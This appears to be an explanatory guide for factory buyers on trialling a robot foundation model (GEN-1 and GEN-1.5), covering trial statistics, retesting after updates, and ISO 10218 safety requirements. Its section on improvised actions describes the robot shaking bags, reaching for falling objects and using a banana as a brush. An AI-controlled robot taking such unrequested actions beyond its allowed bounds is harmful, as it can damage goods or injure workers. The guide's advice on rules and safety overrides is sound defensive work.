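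Stopping early saves fewer trials when the models' success rates are closer. In the towel-folding comparison in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, 17 to 23 trials per model would have been enough to decide between models with success rates of 56% and 92%. A comparison of two other models, at 68% and 76%, was still undecided after 100 trials each, and the researchers estimate that it would have taken about 500. With models at 97% and 99%, about 96 pairs in 100 end in a tie and leave X unchanged.

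A buyer comparing three or more models can use the method from Badithela and colleagues' *AnyRank*, which gives more trials to the models that are hardest to tell apart. It needed up to 50% fewer real-robot trials than other statistically rigorous methods.

### When an update needs a new trial

Generalist AI released GEN-1.5 less than five months after GEN-1, so a buyer should expect to decide often whether to repeat the trial. The company describes GEN-1 as a system, so new inference software, a higher speed setting or a different type of gripper could change the failure rate, as could a new version of the trained network. Any of these changes calls for repeating the full trial. Replacing a worn gripper pad with an identical one probably needs only a short check of 30 to 60 boxes.

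An update that improves a model on average can still make it worse at one job, so a factory can't rely on the average to judge how the model will do at its own work. In TRI's simulated tests, the fine-tuned model did better overall than the single-task models, but it turned a cup upside down in only 33.5% of attempts, far less often than either the single-task model or the same pretrained model before fine-tuning. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never moved from its starting position.

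The contract should require the seller to give notice before updating the robot, and let the buyer go back to the old version. A factory with several robots can alternate the new and old versions on one of them before updating the rest.

Sometimes the robot gets worse although nobody has changed anything on purpose. At 22.1 seconds per box, it handles about 1,300 boxes in a shift, and at a 99% success rate it should fail on about 13 of them. Chance alone would produce 24 or more failures in fewer than one shift in 200, so a shift that bad is a good reason to look for a cause and test again.

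### Improvised actions

Some of GEN-1's most useful behaviour is also the hardest to predict. Generalist AI reports that the model grasps again after a slip, shakes a bag to settle an object inside it, rearranges misplaced items and reaches for falling objects. The company recognises that such behaviour can be a liability, and adds that what a robot should *not* do may matter more than what it must do.

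*Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, describes a robot running GEN-1.5 that learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When the researchers replaced the brush with a banana, the robot laid the banana flat against the table and swept with it. This is impressive problem-solving, but a phone manufacturer wouldn't want a robot to treat a phone the same way.

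Before the trial, the buyer should go through such behaviours and write a rule for each.

| Improvised action | Benefit | Risk | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking a bag | Settles a part that has caught | Breaks what is inside | Never shake glass or electronics |
| Grasping again | Saves the attempt | Marks the part with repeated squeezing | Ask for help after three tries |
| Reaching for a falling object | Saves the part | Moves the arm fast, perhaps towards someone's hand | Never reach past the table edge |
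| Rearranging items | Clears the work area | Mixes rejected parts with good ones | Never touch the reject bin |
| Using an object as a tool | Finishes the job without the usual tool | Damages the object | Use only the tools on a list |

The scorer then gives each attempt two marks, one for the box and one for the robot's actions. TRI's reviewers answered yes-or-no questions such as whether the robot had dropped the apple, and the same format works for forbidden actions. If the robot folds a perfect box after reaching past the table edge, it gets a success and a violation. Combining the two into one score would let good boxes offset dangerous movements.

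A robot improvises mostly when something has gone wrong, which won't happen often in a trial with tidy cartons. The buyer therefore has to cause problems on purpose, for example by pushing a carton towards the edge so that it falls, sticking two sheets together or leaving a glove on the table. Nobody should put a real hand in the robot's way. Over 100 such staged problems, the share from which the robot recovers by itself measures the benefit of improvisation, and the number of violations measures the risk.

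No practical trial can show that a dangerous action is rare enough. If the robot commits no violation in 628 ordinary attempts, its true rate could still be as high as one in 210, or about six per shift. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 boxes with no violation, or 77 days of continuous work. For any action that could injure someone, the buyer has to prevent it physically or with a safety system that overrides the model.

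### What the safety standard requires

The main international standard for industrial robot safety is ISO 10218, revised in February 2025. It concerns hazards to people, so a robot could meet it and still fold boxes badly. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot itself, including emergency stops, speed monitoring and limits on how far the arm can move. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the "robot application", which also includes the workpieces, task program and supporting machinery.

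That definition matters for GEN-1, because two factories with identical arms can face quite different risks. ISO contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. For the same reason, the standard avoids the term "collaborative robot". Only a whole application can qualify as safe for people to work beside, since a gentle arm can still be dangerous if it is holding a knife.

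Part 2 requires a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, and checks that those measures work. The assessment covers intended use and any misuse that the integrator, the company that builds the robot into a working cell, could reasonably foresee. It should also cover improvisation, since Generalist has reported that the robot reaches for falling objects. A sensible assessment would assume that the model may command any movement the arm can physically make, and rely on the safety functions to stop the arm at the boundary. The buyer should test this by commanding the arm to cross the boundary at full speed.

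Nelson Shea (2025), who led the group that revised the standard and works for the robot arm manufacturer Universal Robots, describes other changes in *Warning! Explicit Content*. The 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20. Under Part 2, the buyer should receive a handbook for the whole cell that covers its intended use, the limits of its movement, how to install it and what training people need. A factory that buys the arms and assembles the cell itself must also meet Part 2, which includes writing the handbook.

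The revision also includes guidance on grippers and on stations where people load and unload parts by hand. Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* says this material used to be in separate technical reports. The guidance applies to any GEN-1 cell where an attendant brings card and clears jams. Part 2 has requirements for remote control and cybersecurity, which matter if a remote operator can move the arm or the seller can update the model over the internet.

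Nelson Shea expected the 2011 edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027, so a buyer signing a contract in December 2026 should ask for compliance with the new edition. The buyer should also repeat the risk assessment whenever an update makes the robot faster. With the same braking force, an arm moving 2.8 times as fast needs nearly eight times the distance to stop, so a barrier or scanner that was far enough away before the update may be too close after it.
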